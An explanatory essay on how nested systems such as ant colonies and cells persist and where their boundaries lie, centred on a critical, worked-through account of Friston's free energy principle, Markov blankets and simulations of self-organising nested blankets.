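# How nested systems persist and where one agent ends: the free energy principle and its rivals

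## What it means for a system to persist, and the tools for describing it

Living systems such as cells and societies keep their form while the molecules or people that make them up come and go. Many of these systems are nested, meaning that their parts persist in the same way. A society consists of people, whose bodies consist of cells. Biologists, physicists and philosophers have proposed several theories of how nested systems persist and where each system ends, and the theories conflict on both points.

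Biologists have followed the red harvester ant, a seed-eating desert species, for decades. Gordon (2024), in *The life history of harvester ant colonies*, reports that a colony in New Mexico can live for 20 to 30 years, the lifespan of its founding queen, while a worker lives for only one. An old colony has replaced its workers about twenty times. Its behaviour becomes more stable as it ages, although no worker lives long enough to learn the routine and pass it on decades later.

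An ant colony's queen lays the eggs but gives no orders. When she dies, according to Stanford Magazine's *Life in the Colonies*, the sterile workers carry on as usual for about a year, until they too have died and the colony is gone. Foraging depends on brief encounters near the nest entrance, in which one ant touches another with its antennae and detects the chemicals on its surface. The more often an ant meets foragers returning with food, the more likely it is to go out. Each forager searches until it finds a seed, so foragers return faster when seeds are plentiful. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* explains that the colony matches its effort to the food supply in this way, although no ant surveys the whole supply.

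The other question is what counts as part of the colony. The queen and the workers presumably do, but it is harder to say whether the stored seeds and the nest do. The question is no easier for the human body. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes in one person, and notes that until recently biologists did not usually treat the microbes as part of the individual. It also points out that some ant colonies occupy several separate patches of ground, so a colony does not need an unbroken outer edge to be one thing.

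### Rocks, flames and cells

Some things last without upkeep. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, describe a rock or an atom as stable in an "energy well", meaning that breaking it up takes energy, but keeping it intact takes none. If isolated, it could last for cosmological time.

A candle flame is different, because it exists only far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which all net flows have stopped. Without wax or oxygen, it goes out. The flame also helps to sustain itself. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and vaporises. The heat also drives an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. But burning is all a flame can do, so it has no other way to continue if conditions move outside a fairly narrow range.

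A bacterium changes what it does to stay alive as its surroundings change. It keeps swimming when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Allen and Bickhard call such systems recursively self-maintaining because they maintain their own ability to maintain themselves. (A cell also makes its own parts, which is the starting point of the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production.) The harvester colony is recursively self-maintaining too, since it raises and lowers its foraging as food and humidity change.

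Allen and Bickhard were answering the psychologist David Witherington, who had drawn the main line between living and non-living systems. They draw it at a more basic level, between things that can persist at equilibrium and things that need a flow of energy or matter. They argue that events can be good or bad for anything that needs such a flow, so even a flame has a "normative stake in its own existence". The physical distinction is sound, and a reader can accept it without accepting this much stronger claim about flames.

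### Ashby and Simon

The idea that such systems arise by themselves, and at many levels, owes much to two mid-twentieth-century writers. One was W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* credits a 1947 paper by Ashby with the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print.

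Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces Ashby's argument. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's possible states are not equilibria. A system moving to equilibrium therefore leaves many states behind and stays in a few, which amounts to selection without anyone selecting. Ashby added that local equilibria take the form of subsystems whose parts work together to resist disturbance. Shalizi thinks the argument has merit but is overstated, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all of their states and never settle. He would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states that a system tends towards and then stays in, and work out again where the results hold.

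Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) treats an organism and its environment as one system, because each continually acts on the other, and concludes that the line between them is "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". If a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, one can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is working on. Even the bones of a sculptor's arm can count as environment for the sculptor's nervous system. Ashby granted that anatomy supplies an obvious line, but the line becomes vague when one asks what the parts do.

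The idea of nested levels comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus must start a watch again whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins ten of these into a larger unit, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, though exact arithmetic on the same assumptions gives closer to 2,000. He did not want readers to take the figure seriously. He concluded that complex forms appear far sooner where stable intermediate forms exist, so most of the complex things that have had time to evolve consist of parts within parts. The intermediate forms need to be stable only while energy keeps arriving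 from outside, so cells count as well as crystals.

Simon also proposed a way to find the levels. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good walls between its rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles, each starting at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room nearly agree, while the rooms still differ; after several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through an aggregate, here their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the slow changes. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. The units one finds depend on how weak a link has to be before one ignores it. In a chemical mixture, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond makes the molecules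 the units.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Most of the later theories describe systems with probabilities. A random variable is a quantity that can take different values, each with some probability; the number of ants outside a nest at noon is one. Write X for the variable, x for a value and p(x) for its probability. The surprise of a value is −log p(x), which is high when the value is rare. Entropy is the average surprise, and so a measure of uncertainty:

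H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, meaning the entropy of the pair. If the two variables are unrelated, the joint entropy equals the sum of the separate entropies of X and Y, and the mutual information is zero.

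Sometimes two variables share information only because both depend on a third. The readings of two thermometers on the same wall rise and fall together because both depend on the temperature of the room. Once that temperature is known, one reading doesn't help predict the other, provided the thermometers' errors are unrelated. This is called conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if p(x,y|z) = p(x|z) p(y|z) for every value z that can occur. Equivalently, I(X;Y|Z) = 0, where I(X;Y|Z) is the mutual information that remains between X and Y once Z is known.

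### Markov blankets

In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl used the name "Markov blanket" for a set of variables that makes what is inside it conditionally independent of everything outside it. In Pearl's graphs, each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. A node's blanket consists of its parents (direct causes), its children (direct effects) and its children's other parents.

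The ants can illustrate all three. Suppose the node is whether a particular ant leaves the nest. Its parents are the rate at which the ant meets returning foragers and, as *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity* describes, how much the ant dried out on earlier trips. One child is the number of ants outside. The other parents of that number are the departures of all the other ants. These belong in the blanket because, once the number outside is known, learning that few of the others left makes it more likely that this one did. When all of these are known, the seed supply and the humidity add nothing to the prediction, but humidity becomes informative again if the drying is left out.

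A Markov blanket need not be unique, because adding any variable other than the node itself to a blanket gives another blanket. A blanket separates the inside from the outside as long as every connection between them passes through it, even if it is strongly linked to both. Simon's walls, by contrast, separate rooms because little heat gets through them.

### Noise and steady state

A system that persists still changes, partly by rule and partly by chance. In noisy dynamics, the state x changes over a short time dt by a regular amount, f(x)dt, plus a random amount. The exact future state can't be predicted, but we can track the probabilities of the possible states. When these probabilities stop changing, the system is at steady state, even though x itself keeps changing.

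A steady state may be an equilibrium, or it may depend on a constant flow, as a flame does. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, write that biological systems are not strictly in steady states, but that the description holds approximately over a chosen period, such as the 24 hours of a daily rhythm. The harvester colony's foraging may look steady over a week, but over twenty years the colony grows, changes its behaviour and dies.

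### A worked example

The smallest useful case has three variables: an interior m, a boundary b and an exterior e. Let them follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in which each has an average of zero. Its precision matrix, with the variables in the order m, b, e, has these rows:

(2, −1, 0)
(−1, 2, −1)
(0, −1, 2)

The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which lists how much each variable varies and how far each pair varies together. Inverting it gives a covariance matrix equal to one quarter of these rows:

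(3, 2, 1)
(2, 4, 2)
(1, 2, 3)

So m and e each have a variance of 3/4, their covariance is 1/4, and their correlation is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. The interior and exterior share only about 0.085 bits of information. If someone measures e as 3, the best guess for m rises from 0 to 1.

Now suppose b is known. The remaining covariance between m and e is their original covariance minus the part that runs through b, which is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2)/1 = 0, so they are no longer correlated. The best guess for m is b/2, whatever the value of e, so b is a Markov blanket for m. This is because the probability density is proportional to exp(−(m² + b² + e² − mb − be)), which contains no term that multiplies m by e. When b is fixed, the expression splits into one factor for m and another for e.

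Noisy dynamics can produce exactly this distribution. In each short time dt, let m move by (−2m + b)dt, b by (m − 2b + e)dt and e by (b − 2e)dt, and give each an independent random kick of variance 2dt. The three variables then settle into a steady state with the covariances above. The interior and the exterior never act on each other directly, and at any moment they are independent given the boundary. The lack of direct influence leads to this conditional independence here because neighbouring variables influence each other equally strongly and the kicks all have the same variance.

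This small system has a perfect blanket and a perfect steady state, but the steady state is an equilibrium, so the system lasts as a rock does, without doing anything to maintain itself. Van Es and Kirchhoff make a similar point about a pebble, whose outer molecules one could label as a blanket. To single out living things and agents, a theory has to add something to the statistics or replace them, and five groups of theories differ over what to add or use instead.

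### Five views

The free energy view starts with the Markov blanket and divides it into sensory and active states. It describes anything that keeps such a blanket at steady state as if its interior were inferring what lies outside. In the self-production view, a living thing is a network of processes that makes the parts those processes depend on, including its boundary. In the information view, an individual is a set of variables whose past predicts their own future well. In the goal-based view, an agent extends as far in space and time as the goals it can pursue. In evolutionary accounts, a group becomes an individual when natural selection acts on the group as a whole.

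## The free energy view: a persisting thing has a statistical boundary

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the free energy principle in the 2000s as a theory of how the brain works. He first argued that a system whose free energy grew would spread over more and more states and fall apart, so anything that survives must keep its free energy low. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) called this argument somewhat tautological and reversed it. He started with a system that persists and has a Markov blanket, and argued that it will look as if it is inferring what lies beyond the blanket and acting to preserve itself. Friston and his co-authors have since strengthened the argument by repairing several steps.

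### Which states influence which

The argument starts from a system with noisy dynamics that has settled into a steady state. Its variables fall into four groups. Internal states (m) belong to the thing itself and external states (e) to its surroundings. The blanket between them consists of sensory states (s), which carry influence inwards, and active states (a), which carry it outwards. Each group responds directly to only three of the four:

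| States | What may directly influence them |
|---|---|
| External (e) | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active |
| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal (m) | sensory, active, internal |

This is a case of sparse coupling. In Friston's example of a cell, the surface of the membrane supplies the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath it supply the active states. For the harvester colony, one could count the seeds as external, the rate at which foragers return as sensory, the ants waiting inside as internal, and the rate at which foragers leave as active. The seeds affect the waiting ants only through returning foragers, and the waiting ants affect the seeds only through departing ones.

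*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) describes the blanket as a boundary in the space of possible states, which sometimes coincides with a boundary in physical space, such as the wall of a cell. Friston argued in 2013 that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, because distant parts can then affect each other only through what lies between them. A later section covers the dispute over whether a lack of direct influence between parts produces conditional independence at steady state.

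### Climbing and circling

Random kicks tend to spread a system over more and more states. At steady state the spread has stopped growing, so the regular part of the motion, f(x), must be cancelling the effect of the kicks. This limits the form that f can take. Write S(x) = −ln p(x) for the surprise of a state at steady state. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, then in the simplest case

f(x) = −Γ∇S(x) + Q∇S(x)

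Here ∇S points in the direction that increases surprise fastest, Γ is half the variance of the noise, and Q is a matrix that turns this direction through a right angle. The −Γ∇S part moves the system towards more probable states, and the Q∇S part moves it among states of equal probability. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path, with probability as the height. If Q is zero, the steady state is an equilibrium. In a system held away from equilibrium, such as a living thing, Q is not zero and the state also circulates. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, calls this decomposition "the key result upon which most of this monograph rests".

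The internal and active states seem to behave paradoxically. They do not respond directly to external states, yet they move towards the probable states of a whole system that includes the external ones. Friston wrote in 2013 that they behave as if they know where they are in the space of external states.

An internal state moves the same way whatever the external state is, so its motion equals the average of that motion over all the external states that are likely given the blanket. This average motion is toward higher probability of the internal, sensory and active states, considered without the external states. Typical surroundings have already shaped this probability, so the internal states can follow it without direct contact with the outside.

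### From internal states to beliefs

Each state of the blanket corresponds to a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different distributions always go with different most likely internal states, then the most likely internal state identifies the distribution, much as a mean and a variance identify a bell curve. Friston calls the distribution a belief that the internal state encodes.

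Ramstead and colleagues use "belief" as a technical term, interchangeable with "probability density". They set aside the everyday sense, in which a belief has content that can be true or false.

The pairing can fail even when there is a blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) lists a smooth map between the expected internal and expected external states as a separate requirement. If a boundary has two variables and the interior has only one, many different boundary states will go with the same expected interior, even if they correspond to different beliefs about the outside. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the straightforward form of the argument to things that have more internal states than sensory states and also more active states than sensory states.

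The Gaussian example from the first section, with interior m, boundary b and exterior e, meets the requirement. Given b, the expected values of m and e are both b/2, so the expected interior always equals the expected exterior. (The example has no separate sensory and active states, because both sides push on b directly.)

### Surprise plus divergence

Variational free energy puts a number on how well a belief fits. Let q(e) be a belief about the exterior. The correct belief is the posterior p(e|b), the distribution of the exterior once one knows the state of the boundary. Then

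F = −ln p(b) + D[q(e) ‖ p(e|b)]

The first term is the surprise of the boundary state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln q(e) − ln p(e|b) when e follows q. This divergence is zero when the belief is correct and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise.

The name of variational free energy (F) causes confusion with the free energy of physics, which measures the energy available to do work such as moving a piston. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that Friston often conflated the two in his early writings. He and his colleagues now separate them. The entropy in F is the entropy of a belief about the outside. Lowering F tends to raise that entropy while usually reducing the entropy of the internal states.

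In the Gaussian example, b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When b = 2, its surprise is ½ ln(2π) + 2²/2, or about 2.92 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The correct belief about e is a bell curve centred on 1 with a variance of 0.5, and a system with this belief has a free energy of 2.92 nats. If the belief has the right variance but is centred on 0, the free energy rises by (0 − 1)²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 nat, to 3.92 nats.

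Now let the interior itself supply the belief, so that q is a bell curve centred on the current value of m with a variance of 0.5. The free energy becomes

F(m, b) = 0.92 + b²/2 + (m − b/2)²

As m increases, F changes at the rate 2m − b. The regular motion of m in the original example was −2m + b, which is this rate with its sign reversed, so the regular motion lowers F. If b is held at 2 and m starts at 0, the regular motion carries m towards 1, and the free energy falls from 3.92 towards 2.92.

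The random kicks make m vary around b/2 with a variance of 0.5, so the belief it encodes is on average half a nat worse than the best one. Only the most likely value of m encodes the correct belief, and the argument is limited to that value.

### Perception and action

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) connect the two terms of F with perception and action. They describe a change in internal states as perception. It alters only the divergence, because it leaves the blanket unchanged. They describe a change in active states, which alters the surprise, as action. Active inference is the two together.

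This division is slightly too simple, because action lowers surprise alone only if the internal states update to match. Suppose something moves b from 2 to 1. The surprise falls from 2.92 to 1.42 nats, but the centre of the correct belief also shifts, to 0.5. A belief still centred on 1 is therefore wrong by 0.25 nats.

Action ties the principle to persistence. Surprise in this sense need not be felt. Averaged over a long time, it equals entropy, so a system that keeps its surprise low stays within a limited range of states. A colony that holds its foragers back when the air is dry avoids losing water it could not easily replace, and so stays in the range usual for its kind.

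Friston and colleagues illustrate action with a simulated arm that produces something like handwriting. The arm itself consists of joints that obey Newton's laws, but the model behind the agent's beliefs has a series of points that attract the finger one after another. The agent predicts what it would sense if the model were true, and its active states then push the joints until its sensations roughly match the prediction. The model is wrong about how the arm works, but acting on it produces the expected movement.

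Planning needs a further quantity because a system can't sense the results of actions it hasn't taken. The 2019 monograph includes expected free energy, an average over the probable outcomes of a course of action. In one form, it equals the expected surprise of future sensations minus the information they are expected to give about the outside. A system that lowers it will look as if it prefers familiar conditions but also explores when it is uncertain. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) derives this for "precise" systems, in which the noise acting on the system's own states has vanished. The basic argument does not need this idealisation.

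### The primordial soup

Friston's 2013 paper also contains a simulation of what he called a primordial soup, made up of 128 subsystems that he likened to large molecules. Each had a position and velocity in a plane and three "electrochemical" states that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. These states responded to the average states of all neighbours within a distance of one. Neighbours whose states agreed attracted each other, while a stronger force drove apart any that came too close. Friction and a general pull towards the centre kept the soup together. Friston picked a third of the subsystems at random and stopped them from influencing the electrochemical states of the others.

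After 2,048 simulated seconds, he drew up a matrix, A, showing which subsystems had influenced which during the last 256. From this he calculated

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The three terms pick out the children, parents and children's other parents that make up each subsystem's Markov blanket. The main eigenvector of B gives each subsystem a score for how far it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight highest scorers as the internal subsystems and used B to find their blanket. He counted a member of the blanket as sensory if external subsystems influenced it and as active if they did not. The eight internal subsystems lay close together with the blanket around them, and the active members supported the sensory ones from beneath, rather as a cell's skeleton supports its membrane.

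He then tested whether the activity of the internal subsystems predicted the movements of 82 external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which breaks any link with the interior but preserves the pattern of each movement. For five of the 82, the prediction was better than the best result in the control. The most predictable subsystem was also the furthest from the interior.

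Friston put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. But if the 82 tests were independent, that would be the probability of six or more such results, and the probability of five or more would be about 0.0034. The tests are also not strictly independent, because the subsystems interact.

So there was probably some link across the blanket, but this is weak evidence of inference. Friston himself compared the link to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized because they hung from the same beam. He also noted that the interior might be causing some of the outside movements it seemed to predict. He identified the blanket from the couplings alone and did not check that the inside and outside were conditionally independent given the blanket.

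In the last test, which bears more directly on persistence, Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states but left the forces between subsystems in place. Each time, the cluster broke up within 512 seconds, while an undisturbed cluster kept its form. The cluster's shape therefore depended on continuing activity among its parts, as a flame's does.

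### From steady states to paths

In his 2013 argument, Friston assumed that the system was ergodic, meaning that in the long run the share of time it spends in any state equals the probability of that state. He also presented active inference as a mark of life. In 2019 he widened the claim to every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from its surroundings, and he described larger things as built from the blankets of smaller ones.

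Friston also changed how he linked internal states to beliefs. In 2013 he tried to prove that the belief must match the posterior. He showed that the divergence between them has zero slope and concluded that it must be at its minimum, but a divergence can have zero slope at a value above zero. In 2019 he instead defined the belief as the posterior. He conceded that one version of the resulting free energy could be read as a mathematical "sleight of hand", because it equals surprise by definition.

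The steady state remained a problem for living things, which grow, age and die. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops the steady-state assumption and assigns probabilities to whole paths, meaning histories of how the system moves, instead of to single states. The less a path departs from the regular motion f(x), the more probable it is, and the most likely path has no random kicks. The internal path then encodes a belief about the external path. Ramstead and colleagues regard this as the simplest and most general version of the principle, and point out that Friston's early work on the brain already used paths.

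With paths, independence follows directly from the table of influences, provided that the random kicks are independent of one another. The history of the inside is then independent of the history of the outside, given the full history of the blanket and the starting states. This requires sensory states to be separate from active states. In the Gaussian example, m and e both push on b, so someone who knew the whole history of b and learned that e had been pushing it upwards would have reason to think that m had pushed less. The histories of m and e are therefore dependent given the history of b, even though m and e are independent given b at any one moment.

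The change makes the principle apply more widely, but it also weakens the connection with persistence. A steady state implies that a system keeps returning to the same range of states. The path version requires only that the rules of motion stay fixed over the period in question, and a system with fixed rules and sparse coupling can still drift away from its earlier states permanently. The wider scope now includes candle flames. In 2013 Friston said that a flame could not have a Markov blanket, because the moving gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. In the "made simpler" paper of 2022, he and his colleagues give candle flames as an example of a high-entropy system to which the mathematics applies equally.

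### What its proponents now claim

Proponents now describe the free energy principle in modest terms. Ramstead and colleagues treat it as a method for modelling anything that fits a particular definition of a thing, and write that it "is not a metaphysical statement about what things 'really are'". In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) writes that systems which maintain themselves can, under suitable assumptions, "be described as if they minimize variational free energy". *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) starts with ordinary random dynamics, then gives an equivalent description in terms of information, and only then adds a Bayesian interpretation.

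Friston and colleagues compare the principle with the principle of least action in physics, which gives the path of a thrown ball only once someone specifies the forces on it. In the same way, they say, observation cannot refute the free energy principle, because it is mathematics. A scientist who applies it has to supply a model of how a particular system's sensations arise, and that model can be false.

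Their answers are less settled on whether the principle explains anything. The "made simpler" paper points out an awkward difference from ordinary variational inference, where all the improvement comes from reducing the divergence. In the paper's derivation the divergence is always zero, so there is nothing to reduce. The paper asks whether the talk of inference is then "just teleological window-dressing", and replies that the most likely internal paths match those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track something hidden from noisy data. It says this goes beyond "as if" arguments. Yet the paper on paths says that nobody outside a system can observe its internal states, so one can only say that it looks as if they are inferring external ones.

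The second answer is easier to defend. In the Gaussian example, the term (m − b/2)² measures how wrong the interior's belief is. Apart from a constant, it is also the surprise of finding the interior at m when the boundary is at b. (The two match this neatly because m and e vary equally around b/2.) One can describe the same motion as m correcting a mistaken belief or as m returning from an unusual state to a common one. Exchanging the labels of m and e changes nothing, so the outside infers the inside just as well. Friston and colleagues accept this symmetry as a general feature of the argument. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether the blanket belongs to the system or to the modeller's description.

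### Telling living things from stones

This description is too general to pick out living things on its own. Friston raised the problem in 2013, noting that the universe must contain vast numbers of blankets and asking whether lifelike behaviour was therefore everywhere. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, but saw that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He suggested that living things also move among their states while returning to relatively few of them.

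Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that even two coupled pendulums perform "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that can change how they are coupled to their environment. A bacterium that swims or tumbles depending on the sugar around it would count as adaptive.

The paper on paths classifies things differently, by their active states. Inert things have none, so nobody could ever observe whether they minimise free energy. Among things that act, the paper distinguishes "strange particles", whose active states affect their internal states only through their senses. Such a system has to infer its own actions from their effects, just as it infers the rest of the world, and the paper suggests that this account may be suited to describing sentient behaviour.

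These additions concern what a system does once someone has drawn its boundary. They do not determine which boundary to draw, and Friston pointed out that there are usually many. An animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose the blankets of its cells.

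## How the free energy view builds larger agents from smaller ones

Kirchhoff and colleagues think that this nesting runs through all of life, down to a cell's organelles and DNA, and that it can extend outwards to include parts of a living thing's surroundings. They argue mainly that if we can tell an animal's organs apart, each organ must have a blanket, and so must the animal. This argument relies on the free energy view's own definition of a thing, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that everything we can tell apart has a blanket.

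They also require the behaviour of the whole to feed back into the parts with Markov blankets and constrain them, while each part still maintains itself. The harvester colony seems to meet this condition, since the foragers' collective rate of return affects what each waiting ant does.

The boundary of such a system can extend beyond its skin. The water boatman, an aquatic insect, traps air bubbles with hairs on its abdomen and breathes from them under water. Oxygen from the water refills the bubbles. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of the insect's blanket because it could not keep its free energy low without them. By that reasoning, the oxygen dissolved in the pond would also count, since the insect depends on it too. A better reason is that the bubbles lie between the insect and the water, and oxygen passes through them on its way in.

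Their other example, from the philosopher Andy Clark, is a caterpillar. Inside the chrysalis, most of its body breaks down into a mass of undifferentiated cells before the butterfly forms. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the whole life cycle as one system that replaces one blanket with another. But each blanket belongs to a single stage, so something else has to explain why the caterpillar and the butterfly are the same individual.

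Kirchhoff and colleagues considered what nested blankets would imply, but admitted in their conclusion that they had not shown them emerging. They left that demonstration to separate simulations.

### From small states to large ones

Friston's 2019 monograph gives a procedure for describing one system at larger and larger scales. At every scale, the states obey an equation of the same form:

dxₙ = (fₙ + Σₘ λₙₘ xₘ) dt + noise

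Here fₙ is a baseline motion of state n, and λₙₘ is how strongly state m influences state n. The procedure has four steps.

1. Friston picks a densely coupled state, with some of its close neighbours if he wants a larger interior, and finds their blanket with the matrix B that he used on the primordial soup. The interior and its blanket form a "particle". He repeats this with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.
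2. He removes the interiors. Internal states respond only to their own particle's blanket, so he replaces them with the values one would expect given that blanket, and counts any deviation as noise.
3. He looks for mixtures of each particle's blanket states that die away at a single rate after a disturbance. He keeps the slow mixtures and adds the fast ones to the noise.
4. The slow mixtures become the states of the next level, and he starts again.

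A pair of blanket variables, u and v, can illustrate the third step. If u changes at the rate −2u + v and v at the rate u − 2v, their average decays at a rate of 1 and their difference at a rate of 3. After one unit of time, 37% of the average is left but only 5% of the difference. The next level keeps the average, which decays more slowly than either variable would if the other stayed at zero. The average is also less noisy. If each variable receives independent random noise of variance 2dt, the average receives noise of variance dt.

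Larger levels come out slower because the procedure discards whatever is fast. Friston acknowledges that this happens "by construction", so it is not evidence that larger things in nature are slower. The procedure still suits some real systems better than others. It suits Simon's building well, because the room averages are enough to follow the slow changes. In the example with u and v, the two rates differ only by a factor of three, so treating the difference between u and v as noise would be crude.

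Friston applied the procedure to his soup of 128 macromolecules, which has 896 states, seven for each macromolecule. He grouped the states into one particle per macromolecule, then grouped these into 18 particles and finally into two. He likened the 18 to cells and the last level to a colony of bacteria. Only five of the 18 had an interior, because towards the end of the grouping all the leftover states belonged to the blankets of other particles. Friston also chose how many internal states each particle should have: one at the first level, four at the second and one at the third. He points out that there are many ways to divide any system, so another choice could have produced different "cells" from the same soup.

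The monograph does not specify a smallest thing. It defines each state as a mixture of the blanket states of smaller particles, whose states are mixtures in turn, and so on without end. In practice the calculation has to start somewhere, and in the soup simulation it starts with the 896 variables that Friston wrote in.

The procedure has more trouble when parts are replaced, because it assigns particular variables to particular blankets. Friston assumes that the blanket is well defined over a suitable period. That assumption may hold for an ant colony over one morning, but not over its whole life. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes the difficulty to tying blankets to fixed components, and proposes algorithms that look for blankets whose components can change.

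A more direct construction starts with parts that are already agents. De Vries divides each agent's blanket into states that face the outside world and states that face other members of the group. An ant's contact with a seed would face outwards, and its contact with another ant's antennae would face inwards. If the members affect one another only through their blankets, and certain other conditions hold, the outward-facing states together form the group's blanket. De Vries wants to know whether engineers could build large artificial systems this way from simple active inference agents.

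### Sixteen cells that form a larger one

Both constructions start with a system whose parts are already in place. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) asked whether the parts could arrange themselves. They simulated 16 "cells" on a plane, each with its own blanket. In an earlier simulation, cells had found their places in a body plan that every cell already encoded. Palacios and colleagues removed the plan, so each cell only had to infer whether its role in the group was internal, active or sensory.

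A cell can move and can release three chemical signals, one for each role. The signals fade with distance, so the amount that cell i senses from the others is

sᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|) yⱼ

where xⱼ is the position of cell j and yⱼ is what it releases. All the cells share the same prior beliefs about what each role involves:

| Role of the cell | Signal it releases | Signals it expects from other cells |
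|---|---|---|
| Internal | internal | internal, active |
| Active | active | internal, active, sensory |
| Sensory | sensory | active, sensory |

A cell expects a strength of one for each signal listed in the last column and zero for any other. Three cells at a distance of 1.1 would together supply a strength of about one. A cell that assigns equal probability to being internal or active expects the internal and active signals at full strength and the sensory signal at half strength.

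The free energy of a cell depends on the squared differences between what it expects and what it senses. The cell can reduce these differences by revising the probabilities it assigns to its possible roles, releasing a different mix of signals or moving. Its inference is partly self-fulfilling, because a cell that infers it has the active role also starts to release the active signal. Palacios and colleagues compare describing cells as having beliefs to saying that a folding molecule looks as if it is trying to minimise its thermodynamic free energy.

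The cells settled into a pattern like that of a single cell. One internal cell lay in the middle, with active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. The prior beliefs had not specified how many cells would take each role or where they would end up. The outcome was unaffected by small random differences in the starting positions, but it did depend on how fast the signals faded and how easily the cells moved. Other settings could produce more than one internal cell.

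The layers are not very surprising, given the table. It rules out contact between internal and sensory cells and lets both be close to active ones, so one would expect active cells to end up between them. But the table doesn't determine which kind goes at the centre. Swapping "internal" and "sensory" throughout leaves it unchanged, so some other detail of the simulation must have put an internal cell there.

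There was also nothing outside the group for a blanket to separate from the inside. Palacios and colleagues say that each cell's external states are the actions of the other cells, and that the group as a whole has no external states. They infer from the signals' short range that the inner and outer cells are independent. This can be only approximately true, because a signal that fades exponentially never quite vanishes, and about 5% of it remains at a distance of 3. The simulation therefore produced a structure that could serve as a blanket, but did not show it separating an interior from an environment.

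### Groups of groups

The second simulation by Palacios and colleagues had 16 groups of 16 cells. Each cell now had to infer both its own role within its group and its group's role in the larger whole. The same table supplied the prior beliefs at both levels.

To save computation, they simulated the cells of only one group. They represented each of the other 15 groups by an average, assuming that its cells behaved like those of the simulated group. Each group's signal to the others was the average of its cells' beliefs about the group's role, and each cell sensed the other groups' signals.

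The groups formed the same three layers as the cells had. The simulated group became an active one. Its cells began to take distinct roles within it after the first time step, but they took much longer to all agree on the group's own role, and some remained uncertain until the last step. The slower pace of the larger level resulted from running the simulation, whereas in Friston's procedure it follows from what he discards. The simulation supports only a limited conclusion about 256 cells because 240 of them were represented only as averages.

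These results depend on the prior belief, which Palacios and colleagues built into each cell, that it plays one of the three roles in a larger blanket. The simulations show that parts with such beliefs can reach a nested arrangement, but Palacios and colleagues write that this "does not mean that any free energy minimising ensemble will show" hierarchical organisation. They also report that suitable prior beliefs are hard to find and become harder to find as the system grows. Their runs cover only the final stage of the process, and cells that start too far from the final arrangement may never form a boundary.

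Palacios and colleagues assume that natural selection supplied real cells with the right prior beliefs. This moves much of the explanation from free energy to evolution, since we then need to know why selection would favour cells that are ready to join a larger whole. They speculate that nested systems might have lower free energy over evolutionary time. They suggest testing this by blocking the formation of the larger blanket in a simulation and comparing the free energy with and without it, but left the test for later work.

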